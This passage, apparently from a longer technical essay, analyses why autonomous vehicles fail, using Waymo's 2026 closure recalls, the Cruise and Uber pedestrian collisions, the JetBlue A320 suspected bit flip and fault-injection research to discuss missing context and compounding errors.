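A car can misinterpret a situation even when its network copes with fog, glare and odd poses. Contextualisation means interpreting an observation using the wider situation, including rules, intentions and recent events. For example, an orange cone may look almost the same whether it is cargo on the back of a lorry or one of twenty in a slanting line across a lane, showing that the lane is closed.

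Suppose a driverless car approaches a freeway ramp at night. Its network correctly labels every cone, a "ramp closed" sign and a police officer, all with high confidence. The planning software looks for a path that doesn't hit anything. The cones stand 4 metres apart and the car is 2 metres wide, so it drives between two of them onto a road where people are working. This failure differs from brittleness, such as the network missing half of the cones because of rain, because here the network made no mistake.

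Engineers can tell a perception fault from missing knowledge in a simulator by replacing the network's output with a correct list of objects. If the car now stays off the ramp, the fault was in perception. If it still enters the ramp, the software is missing the information that links the cones, sign and officer to a closed road.

The boundary between brittleness and limited understanding depends on what the network has to label. If developers add "closed road" as a category and train the network on thousands of closures, inferring that a road is closed becomes part of recognition, and a missed closure counts as brittleness. A car with a single network from camera to steering has no list of objects to replace. The distinction still helps developers choose a repair, because training on more pictures of cones will not fix a planner that has no rule for what a row of cones means.

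### DARPA's three waves

John Launchbury, then a director at the US defence research agency DARPA, made a similar distinction in a 2017 talk, *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He divided AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote down their knowledge as rules, as in tax software. The second was statistical learning, which he considered good at perceiving and learning but poor at reasoning. One of his examples was a program that captioned a photograph of a baby with a toothbrush as a young boy holding a baseball bat. The shapes are roughly right, but anyone who knows a little about babies would reject the caption. He called the third wave contextual adaptation and expected its systems to build models that explain how things in the world work.

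The talk's forecast has not held up well. Very large networks have since acquired much general knowledge from text and images by statistical learning alone, and a current model would probably not mistake the toothbrush for a bat. Launchbury's distinction between recognising a thing and explaining a scene is still useful.

### Local and domain models

To act sensibly, a machine needs to represent both what is around it and how those things behave. The first is its local model, the estimate x̂ₖ in the control loop: the positions, speeds and types of nearby objects, and ideally also facts such as "this lane is closed". The second is its domain model, which covers physics, habits and law, for example that children run after balls and that an officer's signal overrides a traffic light. Together they produce a prediction:

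x̂ₖ₊₁ = f̂(x̂ₖ, uₖ)

Here f̂ is the domain model, an approximation of how the real world (f) responds to the command uₖ.

In the case of the ball and the child at the kerb, the local model is complete but the domain model is wrong, because it extends everyone's present motion in a straight line. A better domain model would include some chance of the child running into the road, so the car could slow down early. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to slow from 20 to 10 metres per second. Braking hard from the lower speed, it can then stop in about 6 metres instead of 25. If the ball appears early enough, this context allows a routine slowdown in place of an emergency stop.

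The domain model also has to fit the place and time. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A careful driver expects children to appear from between parked cars outside a school at drop-off time, even if none are in sight. The collision alone does not show whether the car's software accounted for this.

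Context can also be missing from the local model. If an officer tells a car to wait and a van then drives between them, the officer is still there and the instruction still applies, but software that deletes people when they are out of sight loses both the officer and the instruction. The next clear view often corrects an error in the local model, but a gap in the domain model affects every car with that software until somebody changes it.

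### Situations and assumptions nobody listed

Developers cannot close all these gaps by listing the situations a car may meet and specifying a response to each, because no such list can be complete. This is the open-context problem. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene, such as rain, roadworks or a broken traffic light, already give 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Software can manage that many combinations with general rules. The harder problem is that nobody knows all the features that matter, and new ones appear after the car is on sale.

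Statisticians can estimate how much is missing. A method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events recorded

If engineers record 10,000 unusual events on the road and 300 kinds occur only once, about 3 percent of the next unusual events will be of a kind they have never seen. For a fleet with 500 unusual events a day, that would be about 15 a day. This estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds, and it holds only while the cars drive in similar conditions.

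Assumptions are harder to count because people rarely write them down. The AI researcher John McCarthy called a version of this the qualification problem. A rule such as "a boat can carry people across a river" holds only if the boat has no leak, the oars are there, and endless other conditions are met. The rule "follow the lane unless something blocks it" fails in the same way when a lane is closed but nothing blocks it.

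Bloomfield and Rushby trace many system failures to designers drawing the system boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its immediate surroundings. For a driverless car on a freeway, the relevant system also includes road crews, police officers, the office that announces closures and the company's remote staff. An analysis of the car alone cannot account for a closure announcement that never arrived.

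Human drivers have no complete list either, but they mostly manage by using general knowledge to work out what an unfamiliar scene probably means, and by slowing down if they can't. Designers can build in some of the same caution without knowing every cause, but the car then has to detect that something is odd, and stopping or crawling on a fast road is also hazardous.

### Closed freeways and police signals

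Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has supplied unusually detailed evidence about such situations, although it also reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. It recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

The report lists 13 events. One car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, started installing new software on June 16 and began to return to freeways on June 25.

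According to the company, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software recognises construction zones better, changes the priorities and slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

More Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. Citing the recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight events between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways starting November 11. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* pointed out that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of May 18.

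One of those incidents involved a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to get past one on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls slowing down for a first traffic break without knowing what it was, because a police car swerving ahead with its lights on probably does not want to be passed.

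Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, and both appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed lanes, and at the end of the month the only remedy was keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for this problem on November 6.

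The June and November recalls together list 24 closure events. Fifteen happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 24 events are not independent evidence. The events alone also can't show whether the June update reduced the problem, because that would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they met in each period.

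### The Cruise collision

The most serious case involved Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour. She suffered severe injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane invites another crash. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, it explained that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the company, and its 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to that analysis, the woman's feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's side cameras. The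 software briefly detected her legs, but after the impact it neither classified nor tracked her.

A human driver would have known that a pedestrian had just been in front of the car, that the car had hit something, and that nobody was now in view. The obvious inference is that she might be underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

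### How far the facts support a diagnosis of missing context

These cases all look like failures to understand a situation, but other causes could explain many of the same facts. The table adds one more recall from 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross.

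| Case | Evidence for missing context | Other causes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Signs announced the closures | The network may not have detected or read the signs |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Cars drove between the cones, so the software probably treated them as obstacles | The software may have recognised the zone but ranked other hazards higher |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | The car tried to pass police cars that were holding traffic back | The software may have missed the flashing lights |
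| Hand signals, November 2026 | The car obeyed the officer until something hid them | The tracking software may have had an ordinary defect |
| Flooded lanes, 2026 | The car detected the water and slowed | Cameras and lasers can't easily measure how deep water is |
| Cruise, 2023 | The car moved off after hitting a person | The software misjudged the impact and lost track of her |

The flood recall comes closest to the test case, because Waymo says that the car detected the hazard and still responded wrongly. The traffic break is also hard to explain as a failure of vision alone, because several large vehicles with flashing lights are easy to see. The Phoenix events give the weakest support, because Waymo's statement that its cars "did not recognize" the signs could mean either that the network missed them or that the software did not take them into account.

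Wrong priorities are a separate fault from missing context. If the software had recorded that a lane was closed but still steered the vehicle into it to avoid a slow lorry, it had the relevant context and gave it too little weight. The same may be true of some cars that, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early.

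Waymo has the cars' logs and could use them to work out much of what went wrong. If the cones are missing from a car's local model, perception failed. If the model includes the cones but not the closure, inference failed. If it includes both, the planner produced a bad plan. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", readers can't tell how many of the 13 events belong to each group. Missing context is therefore a well-supported description of some of these failures but only a plausible one for the rest.

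### Whether foundation models supply the missing knowledge

Designers may not need to list every situation if the car has a model that has learnt about most of them. Foundation models are trained on text and images that cover closed roads, floods, police officers and much else that no driving dataset covers well. Given a photograph of a scene that nobody planned for, such a model can often describe what is probably happening and what a driver should do.

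Carmakers already use this ability. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's driving system, which has a fast part, which combines sensor data, and a slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. In the paper's example of a burning vehicle ahead, the lane beside the fire may be physically clear, but the slower model can signal that the car should take another route. This is contextualisation in the sense of the test case. Yet Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in October and November 2026, which shows that giving a car broad knowledge doesn't ensure that it always acts on that knowledge. The events don't prove that the slower model misunderstood the scenes, because Waymo has not said whether it took part in those decisions.

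Early tests of accuracy were discouraging. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes. The models often gave plausible answers even when the researchers had degraded or removed the images, which suggests that the answers were based on what is usual on roads. That is dangerous in a car, because context matters most when a scene is unusual. But those models are now old, and a current one would very probably explain a clear picture of a closed ramp correctly.

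Safety depends on how often the car's model is wrong over many trips. Suppose one freeway trip in 500 meets a closure, and the model detects 99 percent of closures but also falsely reports one on 1 percent of the other trips. In 100,000 trips, it detects 198 of the 200 closures and raises 998 false alarms, about five for every real closure. Each time, the car may brake or leave the freeway for no reason. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the car reacts, but it will then miss more real closures.

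The delay from reasoning has become less of an obstacle. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short chain of reasoning before it plans a path. In difficult cases it planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that only predicted paths. It took 99 milliseconds in road tests, less than half the time the example car can spare. A larger model that needed 3 seconds would be too slow to react to a pedestrian stepping out, but it could help with a closed ramp. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 87 metres in 3 seconds, and warning signs for roadworks usually stand much further ahead. A slow model can therefore set the car's speed and route while a faster system handles emergencies.

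Verification remains the largest difficulty. A model's written explanation may not reflect what caused its action, so checking the explanation is not enough to verify the action. Extra training by NVIDIA's researchers raised consistency between their model's reasoning and its actions by 37 percent, which implies that the two had often disagreed before. Formal proof offers little help yet, because a closed road is as hard to specify in pixels as a pedestrian and verifiers cannot handle models this large. Foundation models are probably the best available way to reduce missing context, but engineers still cannot tell how often it occurs.

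### Driving in fewer places

The quickest remedy is to narrow the operational design domain, which takes effect at once and requires no insight into the software. For floods, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall. It also narrowed the domain in November by withdrawing its cars from freeways.

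A limit helps only if the car or its operator can tell when it applies. A map is enough to enforce "no freeways", but enforcing "no flooded roads" requires a forecast or a view of the water. Many situations also arise within the limits or lead the car outside them. Police officers direct traffic on city streets too, and Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if an officer's detour leads onto a freeway that it is not allowed to use. An operator can't practically exclude every place where somebody might improvise, because hardly any roads would be left.

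Bloomfield and Rushby say one way to place less trust in learned perception is to divide the operating domain into much smaller "micro-ODDs". Engineers might collect separate evidence for dry freeways in daylight and wet freeways at night. This makes it clearer where the evidence is thin, but the car has to recognise which micro-ODD it is in.

### Maps and live closure data

A car given advance data about a closure doesn't have to infer it from cones. The Phoenix closures were planned before the cars arrived, and the June remedy includes operational changes to identify such zones better. US road agencies can publish roadwork data in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange.

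The closure data are accurate only if people keep them up to date. If a crew starts 20 minutes early, the map shows the road as open while workers are on it, and if the crew leaves early, cars make an unnecessary detour. When the map and camera disagree, the cautious choice is to treat the road as closed, but then either source can cause a false alarm. The schedule also can't include traffic breaks, which police officers may set up within minutes of an accident.

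Cars could also warn one another. When seven cars enter closed lanes on one day, a report from the first could in principle stop the other six, even if no agency had published the closure. But the first car or a person would have to detect the mistake.

### Remote human help

People can supply the context that software lacks. Waymo's June remedy makes more remote assistance available when a car enters a freeway construction zone. A remote worker who sees cones, an excavator and people in bright vests can understand the scene without special training data.

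Remote help fails when the car's software does not send a request for it. In the test case, the planner has found a clear path and nothing signals uncertainty, so nobody receives a request until the car is already among the workers. Remote help is also too slow for emergencies. Connecting to a person, showing them the scene and waiting for an answer takes seconds at best, and the Cruise car started to move again almost immediately.

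Requests can also arrive all at once. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm, and Waymo said the surge of requests caused delays that added to congestion. If 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute. If 200 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits about five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

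## How the sources of failure combine

Software defects, bit flips, brittleness and missing context can each keep the example car from braking in time. According to the compounding argument, a machine exposed to all four is in more danger than the separate risks suggest. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each source produces errors at some rate.
2. Masking removes many of these errors, but not all.
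3. One weakness can disable the defence against another.
4. Possible interactions multiply as engineers add parts.
5. The risk for the whole machine can therefore exceed the sum of the risks measured separately.

Each source produces errors, but the rates are hard to compare. Engineers count bit flips per billion device-hours and defects per thousand lines of code, and they don't know how often context is missing. To add the risks together, they need a common unit, such as the chance that a car fails to brake in time when someone steps into the road. Converting a defect density into that unit takes so many assumptions that the result is little better than a guess.

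### Failures that need two causes

Suppose someone steps out in front of the example car. The chance that it fails to brake in time is 0.1 percent because of a software defect, 0.001 percent because of a bit flip, 2 percent because of brittleness and 1 percent because of missing context. If the sources are independent and each is enough to cause the failure, the total chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)  
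= 1 − 0.999 × 0.99999 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 3.08%

The plain sum is 3.10 percent, slightly higher than the true total because it counts an occasion twice when two sources cause a failure at once. Dependence between the sources can lower the total further. If missing context caused trouble only in scenes where the network would have failed anyway, the total would drop to 2.1 percent.

If the figures for the four sources of failure are correct for the complete car, the total cannot exceed their sum. The argument that failures compound therefore depends on failures that the separate measurements miss. These occur when two errors together cause a failure that neither would cause alone.

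The example car has 5 metres of spare stopping distance. An operating-system task that delays the images by a tenth of a second uses up 2 metres, and the cropping mistake that makes people seem further away uses up the other 3. An engineer who tests either defect by itself sees the car stop short of the pedestrian. With both defects, no spare distance is left. A single missed image, at 30 images a second, then makes the car travel another 0.67 metres before it brakes, and it hits the pedestrian at about 7 miles per hour.

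### Easy and hard scenes

Errors can also depend on each other because they depend on the same scene. Suppose that 1 percent of scenes are hard, for example because a person in dark clothing barely reaches the confidence threshold at dusk. Suppose also that a certain bit flip causes a failure in 20 percent of hard scenes but in only 0.1 percent of easy ones:

hard scenes: 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00200  
easy scenes: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

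The overall failure rate is 0.3 percent, and hard scenes account for two thirds of the failures even though they make up only 1 percent of the driving. Engineers who injected the flip only into easy scenes would measure 0.1 percent, a third of the true rate. A representative sample would give the right average but might not reveal that failures are concentrated in hard scenes. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, engineers could expect about ten hard ones with two failures, and one failure among the other 990.

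The same reasoning applies to misses in successive images of one pedestrian. If they were independent, a network that misses 3 percent of images would miss ten in a row with a chance of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. But suppose the network misses 2 percent of people in 95 percent of their images, because of an umbrella or an odd posture, and everyone else in 1.1 percent. The average is still about 3 percent, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now

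0.02 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.012

This is 1.2 percent, or 20 trillion times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Ten images take a third of a second, which is too long for the car to wait. To measure this risk, developers have to count people instead of images, because a test set with 30,000 images of 100 people contains only 100 encounters.

### A software release and a suspected bit flip

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an unofficial copy of the preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says the plane lost about 100 feet of altitude in smooth air and clear weather. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The computers that control the plane's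 flight surfaces run conventional software without AI.

The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Wise's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) explains that one controls the surfaces while the other monitors it and is ready to take over. On November 28 Airbus told airlines to remove software version L104 from these computers before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) attributes the problem to one type of ELAC hardware running L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares" and says that earlier software on the same hardware is not affected.

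The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320s in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article by SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 aircraft might need the change. Most airlines went back to the previous version, L103+.

The NTSB had not published a final report by August 2026. In its account so far, it mentions "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and attributes this assessment to Airbus. EASA also cites a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor in *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, and warns that in the worst case, elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. Neither EASA nor the FAA mentions radiation in its directive.

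The bit flip is an inference. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit flip. According to Wise, investigators found no faulty sensor and no physical damage to the computers. That is consistent with a bit flip, which would have left no damage, but the inference could still be wrong if the list of possible causes was incomplete.

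The Sun's role is even more doubtful. Airbus (2025) said in its press release that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt flight-control data. Ryden and Dyer (2025), radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, found this puzzling in *Expert comment* because radiation on October 30 was normal for that altitude. SIDC found no burst of solar particles that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible trigger. These findings don't weaken the case for a bit flip, since cosmic rays also flip bits when the Sun is quiet.

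Visual Approach (2025), an aviation newsletter, also objected that no A320 is known to have pitched down during the strong solar storm of November 11 and 12, before the recall. This is weak evidence against a bit flip. Ryden and Dyer's model put radiation at cruising altitude at almost ten times normal, but only for a short period. If that period lasted five hours, it delivered about as much radiation as 50 ordinary hours. Nearly 700 hours passed between the JetBlue event and the recall without a second known event, so another 50 hours' worth of radiation would probably not have produced one either.

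The order of events is also unclear. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, cites early US information that the drop probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes a fault report in which the airline attributed the problem to ELAC 2. The switch may have been the system's response to a fault in that computer, or it may have helped cause the drop. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, allege that the airline knew of problems with these computers.

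Nobody outside the investigation knows what changed in L104. Daniels suspects that safeguards such as spare copies were missing, and guesses that the update introduced a new function that the other computer did not cross-check. Daniels (2025) first suggested something similar in the online discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, where the safety engineer Peter Ladkin relayed a statement by Thales that it was not responsible for the software behind the function. If so, the computer and the vulnerable software had different owners, which makes it easier for a gap between them to go unnoticed.

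Such a change could matter even if the chips stay the same. A fleet of a million cars with one 1,000-FIT device each has about 300 upsets a year. If the software restores the correct value in 999 cases out of 1,000, 0.3 upsets a year go uncorrected. If an update then adds some unprotected data and 1 percent of upsets hit it, three more go uncorrected each year, making the total eleven times as high. Ordinary software tests would not reveal the problem because no bits flip during them.

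Qantas Flight 72 is a better-established case of two weaknesses combining. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units was sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control software could handle most such spikes, but two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made it calculate that the nose was too high. The Australian investigators, whose final report SIDC quotes, attributed the accident to this software limitation combined with the faulty unit. They considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. The limitation would have stayed dormant without the spikes, which better software would have rejected.

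### The Uber collision of 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with a human operator behind the wheel. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car could still have stopped comfortably. The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

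NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software computed in those seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
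| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels alone need not have been dangerous, since a car should avoid anything that is moving into its path. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. To calculate a velocity, it needs at least two positions:

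velocity = (position now − earlier position) ÷ time between them

After each relabelling, the software had only one position for the woman, so it treated her as stationary. If the label lasted long enough, the software assigned her the usual goal for that type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane is to travel along it. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

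A stable "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the software could then have predicted a crossing from her observed motion. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. In the terms used for the example car, the failure combined unstable recognition, a gap in the car's knowledge of how people behave and a poor choice in the tracking software, but did not involve a bit flip.

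The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking because they were worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently instead of braking as hard as it could. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

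Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. With about 22 metres left at 19.3 metres per second, the car needed to brake at 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22), or about 8.5 metres per second squared, to stop in time. Local police estimated that the car could brake at about 9, but the software limited it to 7. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching 7 from zero would have taken 1.4 seconds. Braking at once within these limits would still have led to a collision at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 to 25. Both estimates assume that the car would have braked even when it could not avoid the collision.

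The Volvo had an emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car avoided her in 17 and struck her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

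That left the human operator as the last defence. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the final six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. Her inattention can be seen as part of the compounding, because Uber's design depended on an attentive operator and the NTSB found that the company had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

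Multiplying small probabilities would badly underestimate this risk. Suppose each of four defences (tracking, emergency braking, the Volvo system and the operator) has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If they are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. But three of the defences had weaknesses that were part of the design and present on every drive, and the operator had spent 34 percent of her driving time looking down. For someone whose crossing led to the same software errors, the chance of a collision was therefore closer to one in three. The fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times, apparently without encountering such a combination.

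Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company said this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the actual impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The newer software also had many other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the improved tracking contributed.

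### Injecting faults into complete driving systems

Accident reports describe a few combinations in detail. To find out how common dangerous combinations are, researchers inject faults into complete driving systems and observe what the car does. The best-known early example is a 2019 paper by Saurabh Jha and colleagues, *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, which tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulators. They measured danger by comparing two distances:

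safety margin = distance the car can safely travel − distance it needs to stop

A fault is critical if it reduces this margin to zero or less. In the example car, the margin is 30 − 25 = 5 metres when someone steps out, so a fault that delays braking by half a second is critical because it adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. If the nearest obstacle is 200 metres away, the same fault leaves a margin of 165 metres.

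Jha and colleagues first injected faults at random for several weeks and found no critical ones. They then built a Bayesian network, a model of how the probable values of some variables depend on those of others, and fitted it to recordings of the driving software. The network predicted how a given fault at a given moment would change the margin, so they could search for the worst combinations of fault and moment without simulating every one. The search found 561 critical faults in less than four hours.

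The two results are consistent because a random fault usually occurs in an uneventful moment, when the car can recover, while a targeted search finds the few moments when it has no room to recover. The 561 faults don't indicate how often cars crash, because the method looked for the worst cases and nobody knows how often such faults occur in those moments. Both driving systems are also seven years old.

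*ML-Driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha et al., 2020) measured the effect of timing more directly by simulating malicious software that waits for a vulnerable moment before it disturbs the car's perception. The malware forced 33 times as many emergency stops as attacks at random moments and caused accidents in 52.6 percent of the simulated drives. Faults caused by cosmic rays occur at random moments, so they are much less dangerous than this malware. The experiment shows that the same kind of disturbance can be harmless or disastrous depending on the scene.

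*Zhuyi*, a 2022 paper by Yu-Shun Hsiao and colleagues, estimated how many images a driving system needs to process each second to stay safe. In the scenes they tested, 36 percent or less of the usual 30 images a second was enough. A car can therefore lose most of its images for a while without danger, provided nothing nearby requires a quick reaction. Engineers who report only how often images go missing omit what was happening around the car, which determines whether the loss is dangerous.

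### Complexity and entanglement

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system's n parts form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 20 parts form 190. Twenty parts also form 1,140 groups of three.

Most of these pairs never affect each other, and good engineers keep them separate. If each of the 20 parts exchanges data with only three others, engineers have just 30 connections to check. But parts can also interact in ways that a diagram of data connections doesn't show. They may share a processor, a power supply or, as with the Uber car's two sets of radars, a radio frequency.

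In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly, or so inevitably, that nobody can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

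Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room went out when the controls sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had actually closed, so the operators thought it was shut. They then reduced the emergency cooling because another misleading reading suggested there was too much water.

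The Uber car fits this description fairly well. Label changes, tracking and the braking pause interacted in a way its developers apparently had not foreseen, and the operator had 1.2 seconds to react after the software recognised the emergency. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. The pause was a precaution against false alarms, and the companies switched off Volvo's braking system partly to prevent conflicting commands.

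His critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents for the amount of risky work they do. Researchers who studied them credit constant training, several people checking the same thing, and staff who are free to report problems. The theory is also hard to refute because people often judge a system's complexity after it has failed. It is useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but it doesn't predict how often trouble will occur.

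Machine learning adds a kind of interaction that Perrow did not consider. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by David Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls it entanglement and sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". A trained model uses all its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter the best weights for all the others. The effect can also spread to other software that relies on the model's output.

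Suppose developers give the example car a new network that finds 99 percent of pedestrians instead of 97 percent. Its training images came from a different team of annotators, who drew boxes down to the ankle instead of the sole of the shoe. At 30 metres the bottom of each box is now two pixels higher, and the software calculates the distance as

1,000 × 1.3 ÷ 41.3 ≈ 31.5 metres

Each team can correctly report that its own part works, but the better network has used up 1.5 of the 5 spare metres. The confidence threshold may also be wrong, because the new network's scores don't necessarily mean the same as the old network's.

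Sculley and colleagues drew on experience with large online services, where engineers retrain models often and many programs use the results. A carmaker can limit entanglement by specifying exactly what each box must contain, updating less often and testing the whole car after every change. Using one network from camera to steering would remove the boxes and the distance formula, but would leave engineers with fewer places to check for errors.

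### Masking, feedback and good records

Most errors do no harm, which is the strongest reason to doubt that compounding makes complex machines hopelessly unsafe. SIDC mentions an estimate of about 60 bit flips per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of the November 2025 storm, when radiation was almost ten times normal, which implies about 6 on an ordinary day. If each of the 6,000 recalled A320s flew eight hours a day with one megabyte of unprotected memory, together they would have had almost 300 flips a day at the ordinary rate, or more than 8,000 between the JetBlue event and the recall. Investigators know of one serious event. The one megabyte is an assumption, but even if it is ten times too high, the vast majority of flips had no noticeable effect.

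Daniels similarly thinks that upsets are common at altitude and that most aircraft systems tolerate them well, mainly because several channels do the same calculation and outvote a faulty one. Even on the JetBlue flight, the second computer took over within seconds, according to Wise, and the autopilot levelled the aircraft.

Feedback control also removes many errors. Suppose the example car's software updates its distance estimate with every image by averaging the previous estimate and the new measurement:

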